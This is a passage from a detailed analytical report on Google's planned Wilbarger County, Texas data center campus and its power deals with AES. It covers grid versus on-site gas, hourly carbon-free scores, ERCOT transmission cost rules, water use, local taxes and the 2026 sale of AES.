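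That figure is probably an upper limit. Cleanview put the capacity of the whole campus at about 1,030 MW, and the PUCT has approved 525 MW of grid load. That leaves about 500 MW for the two off-grid buildings, so Crusoe may intend many of the 20 turbines as spares. On these numbers, gas and the grid would each supply about half of the campus's power, although Axios' *Google eyes natural gas as AI power demand outpaces clean energy* (2026) described the campus as powered largely by the gas plant.

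In April 2026 Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract to buy power from the plant. The plant's future was still uncertain in the fall. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) reported that the plant had pipeline capacity under contract from December 2026 but that questions about permits and water were unresolved.

### Whether Wilbarger shows that on-site gas is unnecessary

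A data center with a strong grid connection can probably run without its own gas plant, as most existing data centers do. Cleanview made a broader claim in its headline, that Google was "proving" large data centers don't need on-site gas to open quickly. The campus has not opened yet, so Google hasn't proved anything about speed.

The project can't show that such a data center runs without gas. In 2025, gas plants supplied 41 percent of ERCOT's electricity and coal plants 13 percent, according to EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston energy news site. Wind supplied 23 percent, solar 14 percent and nuclear 8 percent. These are annual averages, and fossil fuels supply a larger share on a still winter evening, when wind and solar produce little across the grid. The Wilbarger campus would then draw hundreds of megawatts, much of it from gas plants in other counties.

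The arrangement would still use much less gas than powering the data center entirely with its own turbines. Goodnight's permit figures imply about 0.55 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh. At that rate, turbines supplying a constant 850 MW would emit about 4.1 million tons a year. If they supplied only the 2.8 million MWh a year that Wilbarger's wind and solar plants wouldn't cover, they would emit about 1.6 million tons. Emissions from grid power should be lower than that, because many gas plants on the grid are more efficient and some of the power would come from nuclear plants or other wind farms.

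Relying on the grid instead of on-site gas means that someone has to keep enough power plants available for calm evenings, even if the campus needs them for only part of the year. One data center can rely on the grid this way fairly easily, but if dozens of developers did the same, they would all draw on it in the same hours. ERCOT would then need more gas plants or far more storage, and the gas plants Google avoided building might be built elsewhere. The campus will probably also need diesel generators for grid emergencies.

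Google could reduce the shortfall by using less power in those hours. The company's web page *Powering our data centers the right way* says that some of its data centers can move flexible computing work to other times or places. Google's contracts with US utilities include more than 1 GW of such reductions. If Google could move a quarter of the work at Wilbarger, the shortfall on the still winter evening would drop from 803 MW to about 590 MW, which other plants would still have to supply.

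Google's other projects are also a reason not to generalize too much from this one. Google announced Meitner, with on-site gas, a little over three months after the Wilbarger deal, although clean power was available there too. However, Goodnight's unresolved permits support Cleanview's view that gas isn't automatically faster. AES had a site with land, wind, sun and signed interconnection agreements. On-site gas may well be unnecessary where a developer can offer all of these, but few sites have them.

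### Google's record on hourly matching

In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy (CFE) in every hour, in every region where it operates, by 2030. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* calls this the company's "24/7 CFE ambition". The goal is much stricter than the annual match, which Google had already achieved when it set the goal.

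Google scores its data centers to measure progress. The scores for 2019 to 2022 come from its *2023 Environmental Report*, those for 2023 and 2024 from its *2025 Environmental Report*, and the latest from S&P Global.

| Year | Hourly carbon-free share |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 61% |
| 2020 | 67% |
| 2021 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 64% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 65% |

The score has hardly moved since 2020, and Google is very unlikely to reach 100 percent by 2030. Brandt, the company's chief sustainability officer, called the goal a "moonshot" and wrote that it was getting harder to reach because AI data centers were growing faster than grids were becoming cleaner.

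Google's carbon-free percentage stayed flat while its data centers' electricity use rose from 30.8 million MWh in 2024 to about 42 million in 2025. Multiplying each year's total by its score shows that carbon-free supply grew from about 20 million to 27 million MWh. The rest of the supply, mostly from fossil fuels, also grew, from about 10.5 million to 14.7 million MWh.

The share varies by region. In Asia-Pacific it averaged only 13 percent in 2025, which S&P Global blames on a shortage of land for wind and solar. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported 86 percent for the data center in Mesa, Arizona.

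#### What Wilbarger might score

Google's score counts clean power already on the local grid as well as power from the company's own contracts. In 2022, for example, the grid in New South Wales, Australia, was 27 percent carbon-free, and Google's score there was also 27 percent. In the Netherlands, the grid was 42 percent carbon-free, and Google's score was 57 percent.

If AES's plants cover 62 percent of the Wilbarger campus's use, the grid would supply the other 38 percent. Wind, solar and nuclear made up 45 percent of ERCOT's supply in 2025, so the grid power would add about 17 points and bring the score to 79 percent. The real score would be lower because some of the plants' output would come in hours when the campus couldn't use it, and because the campus would draw on the grid mostly when other wind and solar plants were also producing little. A score in the 70s seems likely at full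 load, which would be better than Google's average but well short of its goal.

If the campus ran constantly at 850 MW, it would use about 18 percent as much electricity as all of Google's data centers did in 2025. Adding a campus of that size with a score of 75 percent to the 2025 total would raise the company's overall score by only about 1.5 points.

S&P Global reports that Google has begun buying "granular certificates", which, unlike ordinary renewable energy certificates, record the hour in which a plant produced the power. If the Wilbarger plants issue them, Google could compare the plants' output with the data center's electricity use hour by hour, although it would not have to publish the comparison.

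#### The 2021 contract in Virginia

AES and Google have agreed on an hourly target before. In May 2021 AES announced a ten-year contract to supply Google's Virginia data centers with electricity that would be 90 percent carbon-free when measured hour by hour. AES put together a 500 MW portfolio of wind, solar, hydropower and batteries to meet this target. Google paid AES as the single supplier of the combined electricity and let it choose which plants to use.

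The Virginia contract shows that a supplier can promise carbon-free power on an hourly basis in a commercial contract, at least when it can draw on several kinds of power plant. But in its account of 2022, Google still listed the eastern US grid that includes Virginia among the places where carbon-free contracts were especially difficult to sign.

The companies announced no hourly target for Wilbarger. The energy management agreement could contain one, since AES will be buying and selling power for the campus every hour. But the companies would probably have advertised a 90 percent target, as they did in 2021, and it would be hard to meet with wind and solar without large batteries. The contracts more likely commit Google to buying what the plants produce, with AES buying power on the market when they produce too little.

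## Effects on electricity bills, local taxes, jobs and water

Google presented the Wilbarger project as good for energy affordability. Google didn't set out its reasoning step by step, but its press release implies an argument like this:

1. AES's plants start up alongside the data center, so new supply arrives with the new demand.
2. The plants are close to the data center, so the grid needs little new equipment.
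3. Other customers' bills therefore don't go up.

The project has a different effect on each of three costs that Texas customers share: energy, high-voltage transmission lines, and power plants kept on standby for shortages. Whether the conclusion follows depends on these effects.

### Energy prices

A new data center can raise the market price of electricity for every buyer, though new wind farms can offset the increase or even lower the price when the wind blows. In ERCOT's training example, the price is $35 per MWh when demand is 500 MW. If a 100 MW data center raises demand to 600 MW, the two cheapest plants can no longer meet it, and the price rises to $45 for every buyer. The other customers then pay an extra $5,000 for the 500 MWh they use in that hour. A new wind farm producing 100 MW in the same hour would keep the price at $35, but it can't do so when the wind isn't blowing.

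Over a year, the two likely AES plants would cover about 60 percent of what the finished campus uses at full load. The remaining 2.8 million MWh is less than 1 percent of the electricity ERCOT's customers use in a year, so the campus will raise average prices only slightly. The increase will be larger on calm evenings, when power is often already expensive. In the first few years, the project could lower prices instead, because the plants may produce more than the first buildings use.

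This assumes that the plants would not exist without Google. If AES would have built them anyway and sold the power to someone else, the data center only adds demand.

### How Texas shares out the cost of transmission lines

Every customer in the ERCOT region helps pay for all the region's transmission lines. Bennett and Piracci (2026) describe the method, called four coincident peaks (4CP). ERCOT finds the 15 minutes of highest system-wide demand in each month from June through September. It divides the cost of the lines among local wires companies according to their customers' use in those four intervals, and each company divides its share among classes of customer, such as homes and large industrial sites.

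A large customer that guesses the four intervals correctly can cut its use for a few hours and pay much less for the whole year. In this invented example, the lines cost $5 billion a year and all other customers together use 79,150 MW at the peaks. The last column uses ERCOT's rule of thumb of 250 homes per megawatt and assumes that each customer's bill depends on its own use at the peaks, which is a simplification for homes.

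| | Cost per MW of peak use | Data center pays | All others pay | Cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $63,171 | – | $5,000 million | $252.68 |
| Data center uses 850 MW at the peaks | $62,500 | $53.1 million | $4,946.9 million | $250.00 |
| Data center cuts to 250 MW at the peaks | $62,972 | $15.7 million | $4,984.3 million | $251.89 |

The data center saves about $37 million by cutting its electricity use in four 15-minute intervals, and everyone else has to pay that amount. This comes to only $1.89 per home. But if 20 such data centers were already part of the 80,000 MW total and all did the same, the cost per home would rise by about $44.

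The example also supports part of Google's case. Even the data center that cuts its use leaves other customers slightly better off than they would be without it, because it pays something toward lines that already exist. *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this sharing of a fixed cost among more users the "denominator effect."

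The benefit disappears if the data center needs enough new lines. If customers pay 10 cents a year for every dollar invested in transmission, about $530 million of upgrades would cancel the benefit of a data center that pays for 850 MW. For one that pays for 250 MW, about $157 million would be enough.

#### What this means for the Wilbarger campus

Putting the power plants next to the data center reduces how much power the transmission lines carry on most days. It reduces the capacity they need by much less, because the campus would still need about 800 MW from the grid on a windless winter evening. The lines that served the old Oklaunion coal plant may already be able to carry much of that. Neither company has said what upgrades the campus requires or who is paying for them.

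If the data center and the plants share a grid connection, the campus could also have a low transmission bill without switching off any servers. On the summer afternoon described in the previous section, the plants produce 664 MW and the campus draws only 186 MW from the grid. At the rates in the example, the campus would pay about $12 million a year, compared with $53 million if it had its own connection.

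That discount would reward the campus for using little power at the wrong hours. K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the regulator's staff, explains that high prices used to coincide with the summer peaks but now tend to come in the evening, as solar output falls. The campus could use little power at 5 p.m. and still draw a very large amount at 9 p.m.

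### The PUCT's review of the method

SB 6 requires the PUCT to review how it divides transmission costs among customers and to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. In the March 2026 draft report, the commission's staff found that the four-peak method does not account for winter shortages, uses too narrow an interval (15 minutes), and lets some large customers avoid charges without reducing the costs they cause. Staff also found that even a customer able to switch off completely at the peaks would probably need substantial transmission upgrades, which is a direct problem for the second step of Google's argument.

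On 10 June, Governor Abbott directed the PUCT and ERCOT to protect residential customers from the costs of data centers, and on 24 July he published their response (Lopez, 2026, *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*).

In a proposed rule dated 9 July, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) set out these main changes:

| | Current method | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
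| Peaks that count | Four, from June to September | Twelve, one in each month |
| Length of each interval | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Minimum bill for a large load | None in the statewide method | Based on at least its contracted peak demand, for 20 years |
| Start of billing for a large load | Depends on actual use | When the grid can serve it, even if it has not switched on |
| Cost of the customer's own hookup | Varies by utility, and other customers may bear part of it | The customer pays in cash |

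Moving to twelve peaks would make the charges harder to avoid, since a solar plant produces nothing on a winter evening. But REPAIR's *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates* cites the staff's conclusion that residential customers would see only a "relatively small reduction" in transmission costs. REPAIR is a group of electricity retailers that wants to encourage technologies for reducing demand, so it has an interest in a bigger change.

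The minimum bill matters far more for data centers. A campus that contracts for 850 MW would pay for 850 MW every month for 20 years, however little it drew at the peaks. In March, staff had suggested 10 to 15 years. In the example above, the campus's bill would go back up to about $53 million, and a shared connection would no longer lower its transmission costs unless it contracted for less grid power. AES would be billed first if it is the campus's retail provider, and would presumably pass the charge on to Google.

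It isn't clear how much of this would apply in Wilbarger County. The ban on passing hookup costs to other customers covers only interconnection agreements signed after the rule takes effect, and AES had signed its agreements by February 2026. As proposed, the minimum bill has no such cutoff and applies to any customer subject to the PUCT's separate connection standards for large loads.

The PUCT adopted those standards in September. It dropped a nonrefundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to reach milestones for switching on (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). CSIS had put the proposed fee at $50,000 per megawatt, which would be $42.5 million for an 850 MW campus. Under the July proposal, wires companies would have used such fees to reduce everyone's transmission charges.

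Public comments on the cost-sharing rule closed on 11 August, but no final version had appeared by early December. The commission's mid-December meeting was probably its last good chance to adopt one before the deadline.

#### Driveways and highways

The hardest question in the review is who pays for upgrades to the wider network. The July proposal would make data centers pay for the lines and substations that connect them individually. It includes only a request for comments on wider network upgrades, including whether a customer should pay for a transmission project recommended in a batch study for that customer's particular needs.

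In *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, Masum (2026) considers this the main gap in an otherwise demanding proposal. In June, Abbott directed the PUCT to make data centers fully fund the infrastructure they need, but he did not say how far from the site that obligation extends. Staff found charging for highways appealing and fair, but warned that it would be complex because an upgrade that ERCOT identifies while studying one data center will usually serve other customers too.

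### The cost of reserve capacity

Google's argument leaves out the plants that have to be available when wind and solar output is low. In the Texas market, these plants earn most of their money in a few high-priced hours. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a state Senate committee that on 1 April 2026 the grid was running entirely on wind and solar, with 17 GW of operating reserves idle and unpaid until needed. According to CSIS, about 5 GW of proposed gas plants had no workable way to get financing in the market.

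Texas plans to pay for some of this availability directly, through a new product called the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service. ERCOT was considering two versions, one that excludes batteries and one that lets a battery earn the payment while still selling energy or other reserves.

The Wilbarger campus could need up to 800 MW of this kind of backup. At an illustrative cost of $100,000 per megawatt a year to keep a plant available, 800 MW would cost $80 million a year. The campus would pay part of that through high prices in calm hours and through its share of ERCOT's reserve costs. Under a charge based on total energy use, other customers would probably pay some of the rest. SB 6 lets ERCOT cut off large loads in an emergency, which reduces the backup the grid needs for them, but only for the worst hours of the year.

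Google's argument is reasonably strong on energy prices, at least for one campus. It is weaker on transmission, where the result depends on undisclosed upgrades and an unfinished rule, and weakest on reserves.

### The AES Indiana dispute

Grid costs can be hard to trace to one customer, as in the case of another Google project. On 7 October 2026, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved a plan for AES Indiana, a utility owned by AES, to power a planned Google data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis. The companies and regulators say Google will pay for the whole $737 million project, but a consumer group feared that other customers could pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades (Cassel (2026), in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*).

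AES Indiana makes the case for its contract with Google in *Google pays for what Google needs*. The contract lasts at least 15 years and requires Google to provide financial guarantees, commit to a minimum level of demand and cover any stranded costs if it leaves. AES Indiana projects that its 533,000 customers will save about $770 million over the life of the project because Google will help pay the system's fixed costs.

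The $770 million assumes that Google uses as much power as the utility forecasts, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. At the minimum level of demand, Google would contribute about $300 million. Spread evenly over 533,000 customers and 15 years, the $770 million comes to about $96 a year per customer, and the $300 million to about $38.

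The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, asked the commission to change the deal. It said in *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026) that Google should pay all of the network upgrade costs, even if the data center closes early, and that Google's rates should reflect the full capacity it wants. It also wanted AES Indiana to return any excess profits from the data center to customers and to publish the contract's rates and length, which the utility had marked confidential.

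Even if other customers paid the full $74 million, it would cost them about $139 each, before financing costs. That is much less than the projected savings, so they could still save money overall. But the savings are only a forecast, and the upgrades must be paid for even if it proves wrong. AES Indiana says that Google pays for everything built to serve it, but also that the same lines and substations benefit all customers. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a utility can argue that everyone who benefits should contribute.

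There may be no single right answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the utility would have needed the $74 million of upgrades in eight years anyway, and the data center makes it build them now. Google could owe the full amount, because its arrival triggered the work. Or it could owe only the cost of spending the money eight years early, which is about $31 million at an interest rate of 7 percent. An engineer can't determine which of the two Google should owe. Paullin (2026) reported in November, in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, that an expert drew much the same distinction as the Texas regulators, who said that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center but regional upgrades are not.

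The project also affected a separate case about AES Indiana's ordinary rates. In June, the commission had approved a $71 million increase. On 2 September, it agreed to reopen the case to consider the Google project and the planned sale of AES. The consumer group's program director called this "very unusual" (Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026)). The state's own consumer advocate had also asked for a rehearing (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026). The vote was 3–1. According to News From The States, Commissioner Ziegner dissented because the data center would not be running in time to affect the rates the commission had just set.

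#### How Texas differs

AES Indiana is a regulated monopoly, so its customers can't switch to another supplier. If it builds a power plant for Google and Google leaves, the state utility commission has to decide whether the remaining customers pay for the plant. AES has no captive customers in Wilbarger County, so its owners and lenders bear the loss if its plants there lose money.

Transmission is a regulated monopoly in Texas, as it is in Indiana. A Texas transmission company can recover the cost of an approved line from customers across the ERCOT region, so tracing upgrades to one data center poses the same problem as in Indiana. Texans also get less information about the deal. Indiana's regulator had to examine and approve Google's contract, though the public could not see all of it. AES and Google needed no such approval for the prices in their Texas power purchase agreements.

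### Local taxes and jobs

In Wilbarger and Baylor counties, the most direct benefit of the project is likely to be property tax. AES gives separate estimates for Crescent Solar and Four Horizons:

| | Crescent Solar | Four Horizons |
|---|---|---|
| County | Wilbarger | Baylor |
| Jobs at the peak of construction | More than 350 | More than 300 |
| Long-term jobs | 4 to 5 | 7 to 10 |
| New tax revenue over the project's life | "Tens of millions" of dollars | "Tens of millions" of dollars |

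If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million over 30 years, each plant would pay roughly $0.7 million to $3 million a year. That is significant in Baylor County, where it would come to between $190 and $870 a year for each of the county's about 3,500 residents.

The data center could pay much more in county tax. The two buildings in the state filings have an estimated cost of $1 billion, which would bring in $5 million a year at an assumed county tax rate of 0.5 percent. Servers and electrical equipment could add to that, though they lose value quickly.

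These sums depend on whether the counties granted tax abatements. Under a Texas abatement, a county agrees to give up part of the property tax on a new project for up to ten years. AES and Google have not announced any abatement from Wilbarger or Baylor County, and AES published its revenue estimates without stating whether they allow for one.

Together the plants would have 11 to 15 permanent employees, about one for every 100 MW. The two projects' temporary construction jobs total 650, but there may never be that many workers at once, because AES was already building Four Horizons while Crescent was still being planned. Many wind and solar crews travel from project to project, so some workers will come from elsewhere and spend money locally on rooms and meals.

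Google did not say in its announcement how many people the data center would employ. A campus of this size would typically need thousands of construction workers over several years, and then perhaps a few hundred technicians, guards and maintenance staff. It will almost certainly employ more people than the power plants, but not many for a project costing billions of dollars.

Google also pointed to its $30 million Energy Impact Fund for Texas, announced in November 2025. The fund runs for three years from 2026, and local organizations can apply. It will support energy affordability, efficiency, training for energy workers, and weatherization, which means insulating and sealing homes and schools to reduce heating and cooling needs. At an assumed $10,000 per home, the whole fund would weatherize 3,000 homes. Those households could save a useful amount, but spread across all Texas households,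 the fund would provide less than $1 each per year. Google did not reserve any of the money for Wilbarger County.

### Local support and Archer County's refusal

Greg Tyra, the Wilbarger county judge, welcomed the project in Google's press release, saying it would bring growth and stability that "might have otherwise passed us by". His statement shows that the county's leadership supported the project, but a company's press release is not a measure of local opinion. Any organized opposition in the county has attracted little outside attention.

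By contrast, commissioners in nearby Archer County, which borders Baylor County, voted unanimously on 22 June 2026 to deny a tax abatement for Project Raptor, a data center proposed by Google. The proposed site covers about 2,800 acres, about three and a half times the reported size of the one in Wilbarger County. Archer County News' *County Denies Project Raptor a Tax Abatement* reported that a company called Dynamo Ventures had submitted the request 19 days earlier.

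The vote against a tax abatement did not block the data center, but Google would pay the full county tax if it goes ahead. Texas counties have little power over what owners build on private land, so an abatement is one of the few things they can bargain with. A county that wants a data center could still refuse an abatement because it thinks a company as rich as Google doesn't need one.

### Air cooling and water

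Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove. Many large data centers do this by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporation removes a lot of heat with little electricity, but the water escapes into the air, so the site needs a constant supply.

The Wilbarger data center will use air cooling. Google didn't describe the equipment, but such systems generally use liquid in a sealed loop, or air moving through the building, to carry heat from the servers to outdoor coils cooled by fans. On hot days, compressors provide extra cooling, as in a home air conditioner. The liquid stays in the loop, so the operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally.

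The potential water saving is large. Removing 1 MWh of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 cubic meters of water (roughly 400 gallons). If a campus drawing 850 MW removed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 8 million gallons a day. A town of 10,000 people, about the size of Vernon, might use 1.5 million gallons a day. A real evaporative system would use less than the 8 million, particularly in winter, when cold outside air can remove much of the heat.

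In a heading in its release, Google promises to "eliminate operational water use", but in the text below it allows some use in "critical campus operations like kitchens". Restrooms presumably count too. The promise applies once the facility is complete, so it doesn't cover the water builders need for concrete and dust control. Google also aims to replenish more water than it consumes across its operations and works with two Texas groups on watershed projects.

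Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity, because fans and compressors replace evaporation. If it took an extra 5 percent of the campus's power, it would use about 42 MW at full load, or 372,000 MWh a year. At $45 per MWh, that would cost about $17 million a year. The extra demand is greatest on hot afternoons, which is also when ERCOT measures the summer peaks that determine transmission charges. Nearby Seymour, the seat of Baylor County, shares the state's record high of 120°F.

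Some water use also moves to power plants elsewhere. Wind and solar plants need very little water, but a gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 200 gallons per MWh. If gas plants like that supplied the campus's entire annual shortfall of 2.8 million MWh, they would evaporate about 1.5 million gallons a day in other parts of Texas. Air cooling would still save far more water than it moved elsewhere, and the savings would be in a dry county where a new industrial user would otherwise compete with farms and towns for water.

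## The sale of AES and the risks over twenty years

On 1 March 2026, five days after announcing the Google agreements, AES agreed to sell the whole company to a group of investors for $15.00 a share. AES had nearly 12 GW of agreements with data center customers, and Google had just committed to 20 years, but AES had to pay for the plants before they could run and bring in money under the contracts.

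### Why AES needed money

The 12 GW covered several kinds of business. AES's *September Investor Presentation* (2025) split an earlier total of 11 GW into 8.6 GW of renewable PPAs, 2.1 GW of new demand for its utilities and 0.3 GW of retail supply. In November 2025, AES reported 8.2 GW of contracts to supply data centers. Of that, 4.2 GW was operating, and about half of the remaining 4 GW was under construction.

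At the end of 2025, AES had signed contracts with customers worldwide for 12.0 GW of projects that were not yet operating. Of this backlog, 5.7 GW was under construction. AES completed 3.2 GW during 2025, and at that pace the backlog would take nearly four years to finish. At roughly $1.5 million per megawatt, the backlog would cost about $18 billion to build, some of which AES had already spent.

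New plants also return little cash to their owner at first. AES's *Transaction Overview & Considerations* (2026), a presentation on the sale, attributes this to the plants' heavy debt and to the share of their cash that goes to "tax equity" investors. These are usually banks that help pay for a plant in return for most of its tax credits and some of its cash.

For example, the 100 MW wind farm from the section on power purchase agreements has about $10 million a year left after running costs and pays $7.7 million of that to its lenders. Suppose it costs $170 million to build, with $83 million from the loan, $60 million from a tax equity investor and $27 million from the developer. If the tax equity investor takes $0.8 million of the remaining cash each year, the developer gets $1.5 million, or less than 6 percent of what it put in. The developer gets its large payments after the loan is paid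 off in year 18.

A developer that built 3,000 MW of such plants every year would need $810 million a year, while each year's plants would return only $45 million a year. If it signed contracts faster, it would need more money from other sources.

AES had been raising that money by selling assets. In 2023 it planned to spend $38 billion to $43 billion over five years, using asset sales, borrowing and new shares, according to S&P Global. Higher interest rates then pushed down its share price, which made issuing shares more costly for existing stockholders. In early 2025 it sold a minority stake in its insurance business for $450 million. AES said that by March 2026 it had few assets left to sell.

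AES's net debt at the end of 2025 was $27.6 billion, or $22.7 billion counting only its share of the debt in businesses it partly owned. AES said that without a sale it would probably have to cut or end its dividend, issue many new shares, or both, possibly as soon as 2026.

In a May filing reported by S&P Global, AES said it would need about $2 billion of new equity from 2026 to 2030. That averages $400 million a year, and AES was paying about $500 million a year in dividends, so it could have covered the gap by ending the dividend, though its share price would probably have fallen. AES also cited the Trump administration's obstacles to renewable permits, pressure on utility rates, and doubts about keeping its lead with big technology customers.

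### The buyers and the approvals

Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), part of BlackRock, and the Swedish investment firm EQT led the purchase of AES. EQT invested through its Infrastructure VI fund. The California public employees' pension fund (CalPERS) and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined them. EQT put the price of the shares at $10.7 billion and the enterprise value, which adds AES's debt, at about $33.4 billion.

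The investors paid the $10.7 billion without borrowing against AES, but the money went to the former stockholders. Any money for new plants, such as the wind turbines in Baylor County, has to come on top of the purchase price. The buyers promised "significant, patient capital" for growth but did not publish an amount.

The approvals took most of the year. Stockholders voted for the sale on 26 June. The European Commission cleared it on 15 October, and New York's utility regulator ruled four days later that the sale needed no further review, according to secwatch.observer's *AES merger clears EU Commission and NYPSC* (2026). On 17 November, AES (2026) announced the last approval, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

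Focal News' *Federal Regulators Approve BlackRock's $33.4 Billion AES Acquisition* (2026) reported that FERC approved the sale despite opposition from consumer advocates and members of Congress from both parties, who warned of higher utility bills. They were concerned about AES's regulated customers, such as those in the AES Indiana dispute. AES said it expected no effect on those customers' rates.

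The sale closed on 2 December. secwatch.observer's *AES completes $35.1B GIP/EQT take-private; Falú named CEO, Gluski chairman* (2026) gives a higher enterprise value than in March, although the share price was the same. If AES calculated both figures the same way, its net debt had grown by about $1.7 billion. Ricardo Falú became chief executive, and Andrés Gluski, who had described the powered land deal to analysts, became chairman.

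### Why the shares fell

AES shares traded at roughly $16.40 on the day of the Google announcement. They reached $17.28 on 27 February, after reports that a sale was close, then dropped 17 percent to about $14.30 on 2 March, according to Good (2026) in *AES shares fall after long-awaited $10.7B take-private acquisition is announced*.

Investors had been betting on a higher offer. Once the price was fixed at $15.00, the shares were worth slightly less than that, because buyers had to wait months for the money and the sale could still fail. Someone who paid $14.30 would gain about 5 percent, plus dividends, if the sale closed.

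AES instead emphasized that the offer was 40.3 percent above the average share price, about $10.70, in the 30 days before 8 July 2025, the last full trading day before the first report of a possible sale. Companies often measure from before the rumors started, which is reasonable, but here the starting point was almost eight months old. The February price isn't a clean measure either, since it already reflected hopes of a takeover. J.P. Morgan, AES's adviser, produced a range of $9.75 to $17.50 with one of its methods, so $15.00 was defensible but not generous.

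The bidding gives a better idea of what the data center contracts were worth to a buyer. GIP first offered $15.00 in June 2025, and no one else bid in that round. In late November, weeks after AES told analysts about the powered land deal, GIP cut its offer to $14.25, citing changes in tax assumptions and the operating performance of AES's renewable plants, among other things. AES called the offer too low and got it raised to $14.75. The final increase to $15.00 followed a press report in February that pushed up the shares. The Google deal may have supported the price, but the final offer was no higher than GIP's first.

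Analysts at Jefferies called the price "disappointing". Barclays saw it as a bad sign for the whole industry, whose managers had argued that data centers were raising their returns. Some of AES's problems were specific to the company, including high debt and businesses scattered from Chile to Vietnam. Barclays considered AES's competitor NextEra Energy much better financed.

### The stockholder complaints

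Two stockholders sued AES and its directors in a New York state court in early June, and law firms sent 15 letters making similar claims. They alleged that AES had left important information out of the documents it sent to stockholders before the vote. The two stockholders asked the court to stop the merger until AES disclosed the information, or to award damages if the merger went ahead.

In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 12 June, AES denied all the allegations but published more information, which it said was to avoid the cost of litigation and possible delay. It disclosed that its law firm, Skadden, also worked for BlackRock, EQT and the Qatari fund on unrelated matters, and it gave more detail about J.P. Morgan's valuation. Complaints like these are common in large US mergers, and companies often respond this way.

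Two weeks later, stockholders voted 479.1 million shares in favor and 10.1 million against, according to AES's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 26 June. The votes in favor made up 98 percent of the shares voted and about 67 percent of all shares. Many stockholders may have disliked the price but still preferred $15.00 in cash to a dividend cut.

### What a new owner changes in an existing PPA

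A change of owner doesn't normally alter a PPA's price, length or volume. The seller in a PPA is usually a company that owns just one plant. In this sale the investors bought the parent, the AES Corporation, which still owns its subsidiaries, so nobody had to transfer the Google contracts.

A PPA may require the power buyer's consent to a change of control, or allow one only if the new owner has enough money and experience. AES's lenders had similar rights. AES's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 19 March reported that AES had amended its credit agreements to permit the new owners. Whether Google had such a right is not public. Newspapers had been reporting a possible sale for months when Google signed, so its lawyers presumably dealt with the question.

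The new owners will mainly influence decisions that the contracts leave open. They can decide how quickly to start a project like Crescent Solar, unless the PPA obliges AES to build it, and how much to invest if Google wants more power for later phases. Because the new owners are wealthier, AES is less likely to run short of cash halfway through a project, but their wealth doesn't oblige them to fund one that no longer looks profitable.

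AES's own credit still matters if it has guaranteed the plants' obligations to Google. The investors told AES that they intended to keep its investment-grade rating and avoid adding debt at its parent companies. They also planned to replace the fixed dividend with a flexible one, which could leave more cash in the business. The owners could change these plans.

Google will probably deal with at least one more owner of AES or of the plants before the contracts end. Infrastructure funds commonly plan to sell their investments after about ten years, while contracts that start in 2028 would run until 2048.

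### What the public will still be able to learn

AES left the New York Stock Exchange in December and plans to end its registration with the federal securities regulator. It will then no longer have to publish the annual and quarterly reports that gave the construction dates for Four Horizons and the income from selling development projects. AES had already canceled the earnings call planned for 3 March, where analysts could have asked about the Google agreements. Its lenders will still receive financial information, but AES may not have to make it public.

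The US Energy Information Administration will still publish the construction status and output of individual power plants, and ERCOT will still release detailed data on generators after 60 days. PUCT filings may show changes to the interconnection agreements. An outsider could use these records to check whether the plants opened on time and how much they produced. The contract price will be harder to find. In most of the country, power sellers report their contracts to FERC, but sales within ERCOT are generally exempt.

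### Who bears the main risks

The table assumes ordinary contract terms, under which Google pays a fixed price for whatever the plants produce. The last column lists the unpublished terms that could change the answer.

| Risk | Who probably bears most of it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The plants open late | AES, up to a limit on damages | The damages and the date when Google may cancel |
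| Equipment costs more | AES | Any right to raise the price |
| The plants produce too little | AES loses sales, and Google buys replacement power | Any guaranteed output |
| Power prices fall | Google during the contract, AES afterward | How much of the output Google buys |
| Google needs less computing | Google | Any right to reduce its purchases |
| New curtailment rules | Google for the data center, either side for the plants | Clauses on changes in law and lost output |
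| One side defaults | The other side, beyond any guarantee | The size and source of the guarantees |

#### Construction and equipment

If AES owed damages of $150 per megawatt for each day of delay, a six-month delay to the 945 MW wind farm would cost it about $26 million. That would roughly cover Google's extra cost if Google had to buy the missing energy at $60 per MWh instead of $45. AES would lose far more if the delay made the wind farm miss its tax-credit deadline, because the production credit could be worth about $100 million a year for ten years.

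The data center could also be delayed, for example if ERCOT's suspension of approvals lasted into 2028. Google would then probably have to pay for wind power it couldn't use and resell it. At a contract price of $45 per megawatt-hour and a market price of $30, it would lose about $50 million a year. The contracts may have terms covering a delay by ERCOT, since neither company would be at fault.

At $1.7 million per megawatt, Four Horizons would cost about $1.6 billion, so a 10 percent overrun would add $160 million. To recover that over 20 years with an 8 percent return, AES would need about $5 more per MWh. AES usually signs the power contract before construction starts, which leaves it exposed if costs rise later. Its annual report says some contracts pass certain costs on to the customer, but not whether Google's do. The risk is smaller for Four Horizons than for Crescent because Four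 Horizons already has its turbines under contract. AES's partner, which owns 25 percent of the wind farm, would presumably share any loss.

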